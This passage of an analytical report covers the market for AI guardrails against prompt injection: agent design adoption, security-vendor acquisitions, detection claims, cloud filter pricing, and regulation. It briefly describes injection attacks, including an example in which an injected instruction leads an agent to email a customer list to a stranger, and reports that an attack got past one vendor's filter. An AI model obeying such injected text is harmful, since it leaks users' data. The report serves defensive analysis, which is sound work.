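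It is unclear how many companies use CaMeL or an equally thorough design. *Ten Months After CaMeL, Where Are the Secure AI Agents?* (Pignati, 2026) suggests by its title that secure agents are scarce, but Pignati wrote it for NeuralTrust, which sells a competing kind of protection. Companies also seldom publish how their agents work, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence that nobody has adopted these designs.

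There are clear reasons for adoption to be slow. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format, because the planning model writes code to process outputs it has not seen. They consider this a modest, one-time task for a company, but someone also has to write and update the security policies. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison because the test could not accommodate CaMeL's interpreter and policies without replacing the core of the defence. A company with an existing agent may face similar difficulties. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than filters and prompt-based defences, partly because it has to write long programs.

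Users may also undermine the protection, because they start approving everything if the system asks for approval too often. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged this problem, and Willison worries about it. Stricter policies produce more requests, so a company that adopts them may make its users less careful.

Zenity Labs adds that companies have commercial reasons to remove existing limits on their agents. Anthropic had been reluctant to let Claude browse the web, and OpenAI had kept its browsing agent in a separate experimental product. Both had dropped these restrictions by summer 2025. Customers notice when an agent cannot do something, but they may never learn of an attack that a restriction prevented.

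Parameterised queries met much less of this resistance. They require little effort from programmers, and visitors to a website lose nothing. But SQL injection remained common until frameworks and interfaces made the safe method easier than the unsafe one. The equivalent for agents would be development tools that separate planning from reading unless a programmer deliberately turns the separation off. This separation would suit agents that do predictable work, such as filing invoices, better than those that customers buy to handle unpredictable tasks.

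## Who buys and sells AI guardrails, and why

A company that does not want to redesign its agents can put a filter in front of them, and it can increasingly buy that filter from the vendor that already supplies its antivirus, email security or web application firewall. Between 2024 and 2026 these vendors bought many of the start-ups that developed guardrails, while the large cloud providers built their own. Sellers also advertise guardrails as a way to satisfy regulators and auditors, although no rule yet requires them as clearly as the payment card standard requires a web application firewall.

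### The start-ups and their buyers

The table lists purchases that the buyers announced themselves.

| Date | Buyer | Start-up | Founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 (completed) | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | 2019 |
| July 2025 (completed) | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | 2022 |
| August 2025 (agreed) | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | 2023 |
| September 2025 (agreed) | Check Point | Lakera | 2021 |
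| September 2025 (agreed) | CrowdStrike | Pangea | 2021 |
| September 2025 (completed) | F5 | CalypsoAI | 2018 |
| February 2026 (completed) | Proofpoint | Acuvity | 2023 |
| November 2026 (announced) | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | 2018 |

Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists other acquisitions, including Cato Networks' purchase of Aim Security and Tenable's purchase of Apex Security. Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, treats security vendors' purchases of AI specialists as one of the main themes of 2026.

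Several of the buyers took part in the older markets. Cisco had bought the spam-filter company IronPort in 2007, F5 had acquired the rights to an early web application firewall, and Proofpoint still filters email. They could add guardrails to products that already handled their customers' data. Cisco's *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024) explains that the company would build Robust Intelligence's technology into its networking and security products so that they could inspect customers' AI traffic.

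CrowdStrike had won business customers from the antivirus companies with endpoint detection and response. CrowdStrike (2025) promised to apply the same model to AI using Pangea's technology. It put the resulting product, "AI detection and response", on general sale in December 2025, three months after agreeing to buy Pangea.

The start-ups gained access to customers. Prompt Security's management expected SentinelOne's sales force and customer base to let the start-up reach almost any organisation. Customers may prefer to deal with fewer suppliers. Palo Alto Networks (2025) quotes an executive at Leidos, an American government contractor, who welcomed relying on one vendor for the whole job. It also quotes the head of security at TELUS Digital, who liked seeing what calls AI tools were making. Palo Alto Networks chose both quotes, and Leidos is also its business partner, so they are weak evidence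 of what the typical buyer wants.

### How quickly they sold

The first six start-ups in the table were acquired two to seven years after they were founded, with a median of four. Techzine's *SentinelOne strengthens AI protection with Prompt Security deal* gives the age of the youngest, Prompt Security, as two years. The leading spam-filter companies stayed independent for longer: Brightmail for six years, IronPort for seven, Postini for eight and MessageLabs for nine. Among the early web application firewalls, AppShield's maker was acquired five years after launching the product, and ModSecurity was acquired after about four.

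Founding dates understate the difference, because CalypsoAI and Robust Intelligence began by protecting other kinds of machine learning and only later turned to chatbots. Prompt injection was not named until September 2022, so any product designed to detect it was at most three years old when the 2025 wave arrived.

Antivirus companies were buying competitors by the 1990s. Symantec bought Central Point, another maker of antivirus software, in 1994, and McAfee's parent company bought the British vendor Dr Solomon's in 1998, ten years after its scanner first went on sale. Acquisitions in antivirus look much slower if only the survivors are counted, since McAfee stayed independent for 23 years, until Intel agreed to buy it, and AVG for about 25.

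The start-ups may have sold themselves sooner because they found that a guardrail was too small a product to support a company, or because they received good offers. Large security companies that had cash and regularly bought newcomers were also much rarer in the 1990s. The dates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### What the buyers acquired besides a filter

Most of these start-ups sold more than attack detection. Prompt Security puts a small program and browser extensions on employees' computers to find out which AI tools they use, including ones their employer has not approved. SentinelOne's *A New Chapter for AI and Cybersecurity* adds that the product records every prompt and response, and can remove confidential details before they leave the company. An employer that mainly fears leaking customer records through a chatbot could find the product worth its price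 even if it stopped no prompt injections.

In 2026, Palo Alto Networks bought Portkey, which makes an AI gateway, a service that all of a company's requests to AI models pass through. Palo Alto Networks (2026) plans to use the gateway to look for attacks, and also to choose a model for each request, track spending and check each agent's identity.

Fiddler AI filters prompts and answers with a set of models that it says add less than 80 milliseconds to a request. It also helps developers test an agent before release and trace which step went wrong. CrowdStrike had owned Pangea's filter for about a year when it announced that it was buying Fiddler and Dreadnode, which stages attacks on customers' agents. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike also introduced a "kill switch" that lets an administrator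 shut down an agent, cut off its network access and stop it from starting again. The switch works however the attacker worded the injection, provided that somebody notices the agent's behaviour in time.

Some of the buyers came from outside the security industry. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose software finds security problems in AI applications during development. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI would add it to Frontier, its platform for building and managing agents. Anaconda, which distributes programming tools, bought Enkrypt AI in August, and Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, announced in September that it was buying Guardrails AI. For these three buyers, guardrails or tests are part of an AI product. OpenAI's purchase is the closest to Microsoft's moves in antivirus because OpenAI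 owns the model being protected, but Promptfoo is a testing tool and does not replace a runtime filter.

### Who is left

Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a small directory last updated on 20 November 2026, lists 17 products. Six belong to companies that larger firms have bought or agreed to buy. Another eight come from large technology or security companies that developed their own: Akamai, Amazon, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The other three are Lasso Security, NeuralTrust and Vigil. Vigil has had no new code since January 2024.

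The directory is incomplete. It omits HiddenLayer, for instance, which was still independent and attracting investors in September (Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). A count of products also doesn't measure how many customers each one has. Still, a similar list of antivirus or spam-filter makers, drawn up three years after the first products appeared, would probably have included more independent companies.

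The free tools have lost support too. Protect AI had published two open-source detectors, Rebuff and LLM Guard. It archived Rebuff on 16 May 2025, less than three weeks after Palo Alto Networks announced that it would buy the company. Rebuff's last release was in January 2024, so its developers had apparently lost interest before the deal, although the timing of the archiving is suggestive. LLM Guard is a clearer loss. Cankurt, in *LLM Guard*, counts 15 input scanners and 20 output scanners, and dates the last release to May 2025. The tool's owner formally archived it in July 2026, so anyone still running it has a filter that nobody updates against new attacks.

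ModSecurity went through something similar when Trustwave stopped supporting it, but OWASP took it over. Of the five open-source guardrails in the directory, two are now inactive and Harvey is buying the company behind a third. Nvidia and Meta maintain the other two, and both have their own reasons to want AI applications to spread.

### What buyers learn about detection

The announcements contain few figures on how well the products work. Check Point (2025) states that Lakera detects more than 98% of attacks, with false positives below 0.5% and a delay of less than 50 milliseconds. CrowdStrike claimed "up to 99% efficacy" for Pangea, which a footnote attributes to internal tests. Neither company described the attacks, and "efficacy" could mean several things.

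If Lakera's figures hold for a customer's own traffic and one prompt in a thousand is an attack, only about 16% of alarms would be real. That would be workable for a company with analysts to read the alarms, and it is much better than most detectors' results in independent tests. But a detector's score can fall sharply on material unlike its training data, and an attacker who can try again will look for the 2% of attacks it misses. A buyer would need a trial on its own documents and tool outputs to find out whether Lakera's figures hold there.

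### Filters that come with a firewall or a cloud

Companies that sell web application firewalls had an obvious route into this market, because they already receive the requests that visitors send to a chatbot. Cloudflare, Akamai and F5 all now sell AI filters, and Cloudflare's is part of its firewall. Fortinet, which makes network firewalls, announced in October 2026 that its firewall customers could also get its AI filter as a cloud service. The table shows what some providers include and charge for. The rows for Microsoft, Amazon and Google give their 2025 terms.

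| Provider | Included or free | Costs extra |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Finding which of a site's pages use an AI model | Detecting injections, personal data and unsafe topics (Enterprise customers only) |
| Microsoft Azure | A jailbreak filter, on by default for OpenAI's models | Prompt Shields for other applications, charged by volume |
| Amazon Bedrock | Filters for chosen words | Harmful-content and prompt-attack filters, charged by volume |
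| Google Cloud | Model Armor for the first 2 million tokens a month | Further tokens |
| Akamai and F5 | – | The whole filter, as a separate product |

When Cloudflare announced its filter in 2024, it promised "security by default, for free", but only to customers who ran their models on its own service, Workers AI. By 2026, the only step it offered on every plan was the first, which identifies the parts of a site that use an AI model. Cloudflare does this by watching how pages behave, since many AI features, such as a product search, have no chat window. Customers on cheaper plans can therefore learn that they have something to protect but cannot buy the detector. By contrast, Cloudflare gave its React2Shell rules to everyone. The difference is probably due to cost, because running several models on each prompt takes far more computation than matching a pattern.

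The cloud providers' filters are cheap. In December 2024, Amazon cut its price to 15 cents per 1,000 blocks of text, each of up to 1,000 characters. An agent that reads twenty tool results of 4,000 characters each would use 80 blocks, which would cost about 1.2 cents. Google charged 10 cents per million tokens, so the same task would cost even less. For most buyers, the damage from false alarms will matter more than these fees.

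Antivirus companies had about two decades to build their businesses before Microsoft gave away its own antivirus software. Guardrail makers had almost no time before Microsoft and Amazon both introduced filters against prompt attacks in spring 2024, which was before any of the purchases in the first table. Start-ups therefore had to persuade customers to pay for something better than a filter they could switch on in their cloud account.

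Companies that sell independent filters often argue that a customer with several AI models needs a single filter for all of them. F5 (2025) calls its product "model-agnostic", and SentinelOne makes the same point about Prompt Security. This advantage is limited, because customers can also use Amazon's and Google's filters with models that run elsewhere. The case for an independent filter is stronger when text must not leave the customer's own computers, or when the customer wants to monitor staff who use many outside AI services.

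A bundled filter can also make customers feel safer than they are. When Nasr and colleagues tested Google's Model Armor on an agent, it hardly reduced the success of an off-the-shelf attack, and a customer who sees only that the filter is on would not know this. Microsoft's filter checks the user's own prompts by default, but in 2025 customers had to turn on the check for instructions hidden in documents, which is the important one for an agent that reads email. According to Agent Security Index, Microsoft's filter can also scan what some tools return to an agent, but this feature was still in preview in November 2026.

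### Compliance in the sales pitch

Vendors already sell guardrails as evidence for auditors. F5 promises audit trails and ready-made templates for different regulations, and lists policies for the EU AI Act and for payment card data that customers can use from the first day. Help Net Security's *F5 moves to secure generative AI with CalypsoAI acquisition* repeats the claim that the product makes it easier to meet European requirements. Cisco says all of Robust Intelligence's tests correspond to "industry and regulatory standards like OWASP and MITRE ATLAS", although neither of those is a regulation.

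Vendors of web application firewalls marketed their products in a similar way after 2008, but they could cite a requirement with a deadline. The next table shows which of the main AI texts name a filter and what the others specify instead.

| Text | Who has to follow it | Does it name a filter? | What it mainly asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Makers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 | No | A result, in general terms |
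| ETSI's baseline for AI security | Nobody, unless a contract or law adopts it | Not as a requirement | A process |
| OWASP's list for language-model applications | Nobody | Yes, among seven measures | Advice |
| NIST's AI security work | Mainly US federal agencies | Not as a required product | A process |
| Card industry's AI guidance | Nobody | Not as a requirement | A process |
| AIUC-1, an insurance-related standard | Companies that want its certificate | Yes, as an option | Regular outside tests |
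| White House commitments of 2026 | Six technology companies | No | A process, with outside audits |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act has the most legal force. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score borrowers, but not normally to a shop's customer-service chatbot. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and withstand attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. The article lists several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err, and calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". Such measures could include a filter or a design that keeps untrusted text away from an agent's tools.

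These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys. European standards bodies are writing standards that companies can follow to show compliance. If one of those standards described input filtering as the normal way to meet Article 15, it could create far more demand for filters than the law's wording does.

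ETSI, a European standards body, built its baseline (EN 304 223) on a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's whole life, from assessing threats and testing before release to logging its activity and disposing of it safely. NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including agents. In January 2026 it also asked for comments on how to secure agents, and named prompt injection from outside data as one of the risks. Federal agencies already have to choose their controls from the catalogue, so NIST's choices affect what they and their suppliers buy. Even so, a control usually describes a task, such as checking input, and the agency decides how to do it.

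Prompt injection comes first in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. The list recommends filtering input and output, restricting the application's privileges, requiring a person's approval for risky actions, marking outside content and testing with simulated attacks. It also warns that nobody knows whether a foolproof defence exists. The list has no legal force, but lists like it can acquire some. An early version of the payment card security standard told merchants to follow guidelines such as OWASP's when writing web applications. An auditor or a large customer could similarly ask suppliers which of the 2025 list's measures they have.

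In 2025, the PCI Security Standards Council published principles for using AI in payment systems. These are guidance and add no requirements to the card industry's security standard. Requirement 6.4.2 of that standard already obliges a shop with a chatbot on its payment site to have an automatic defence against "web-based attacks". The requirement contains no reference to prompts, and an ordinary web application firewall does not check them for malicious instructions. If the council decided that prompt injection counts as a web-based attack, companies such as Cloudflare could immediately sell protection against it to their existing customers.

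### Insurers, audits and surveys

Insurers have influenced which security products companies buy in the past. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many refused to cover businesses that did not require multi-factor authentication for staff logins, and they began asking applicants about endpoint detection and response. With AI, some have excluded the risk instead. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in liability policies from January 2026. A company whose policy excludes AI losses may want a guardrail more, since it bears those losses itself, but its insurer has no reason to ask whether it has one.

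The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company arranges insurance for AI agents and has its own standard, AIUC-1. The 2025 version made real-time input filtering optional but required outsiders to test how well the agent resists attack. This comes closer than the other texts to checking whether a defence works. The standard's reach is still small compared with the card networks', because a company that doesn't want the certificate or the insurance can ignore it.

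The White House commitments cover AI developers rather than their customers. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. An auditor might look at how a developer tests its jailbreak classifiers, but these six companies build their own filters, so the audits are unlikely to add much to other vendors' guardrail sales.

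Surveys provide little evidence of how many buyers want guardrails for compliance, and the two described here don't show why anyone bought one. When Cisco announced the Robust Intelligence deal, it cited its own survey, in which 95% of respondents expected AI to affect their infrastructure and security significantly. The announcement gave no sample size, and respondents could expect such effects without planning to buy anything. Gartner, a research firm that sells advice to both buyers and vendors, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in spring 2025, and 32% reported that attackers had used prompts against their organisation's AI applications in the previous year. This suggests that some companies have a direct reason to want protection, though the respondents may have counted harmless experiments as attacks.

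### Whether anything plays the part of Requirement 6.6

The card industry's Requirement 6.6 named a product that merchants could buy, applied to a vast number of ordinary businesses, had a near deadline and was backed by a contract that merchants needed to keep. No AI rule or guideline combines all four features. Article 15 is binding, but it leaves the method open, covers a limited set of uses and will not apply for another year. OWASP's list names filters but is not binding, and the outside tests in AIUC-1 apply only to those who volunteer for them.

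Compliance probably drives some guardrail purchases, but less strongly than it does for older security products. A bank that expects an auditor to ask about AI can buy a product with logs and templates to show the auditor. A software supplier may buy one because a large customer's security questionnaire includes a question about how it handles prompt injection. This demand is hard to measure because such questionnaires are private, but it may already exceed the demand from any published rule.

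A firm requirement would have advantages. Many companies that deploy a chatbot have nobody who understands prompt injection, and would otherwise do nothing. A rule would set a deadline and get their security staff a budget. Even a mediocre filter keeps a record that investigators can use after an incident. If enough customers had to comply, cloud providers might turn on their filters for everyone, at a cost of a cent or two per task. Some firms that bought a web application firewall to satisfy an assessor later used it for more than the rule required.

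An auditor can easily see whether a guardrail is present, but not whether it works. In a test of agents, one detector caught 82% of the attacks and another caught 0.5% at the same false-positive rate. Both would satisfy a rule requiring "a filter against prompt injection", and a buyer with no other motive would choose whichever was cheaper or raised fewer alarms. That may be the worse detector, because a filter that flags almost nothing rarely annoys customers.

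Such a rule can also penalise the better-protected company. Suppose one firm lets its agent read any email and write to any address, and runs a filter that only raises alerts, which nobody reads. A second firm has no filter, but its agent can send messages only to colleagues. An injected instruction to email the customer list to a stranger may well succeed at the first firm but cannot at the second. An assessor with a checklist would still pass the first firm and fail the second, which might then spend money on a filter it hardly needs.

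Requiring a minimum detection rate would remove some of these problems, but vendors would probably tune their products to the official test. Tests by people who adapt their attacks are harder to prepare for, but two teams of testers may reach different results, and the tests cost more than small companies could afford. A vendor could commission one test for all its customers, but they would learn little about how the product handles their own documents and tools, and the vendor would be paying the tester.

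Limits on what an agent can do are easier to audit. An assessor can tell the agent to email a stranger or pay a new supplier without approval, then check whether the software allows it.
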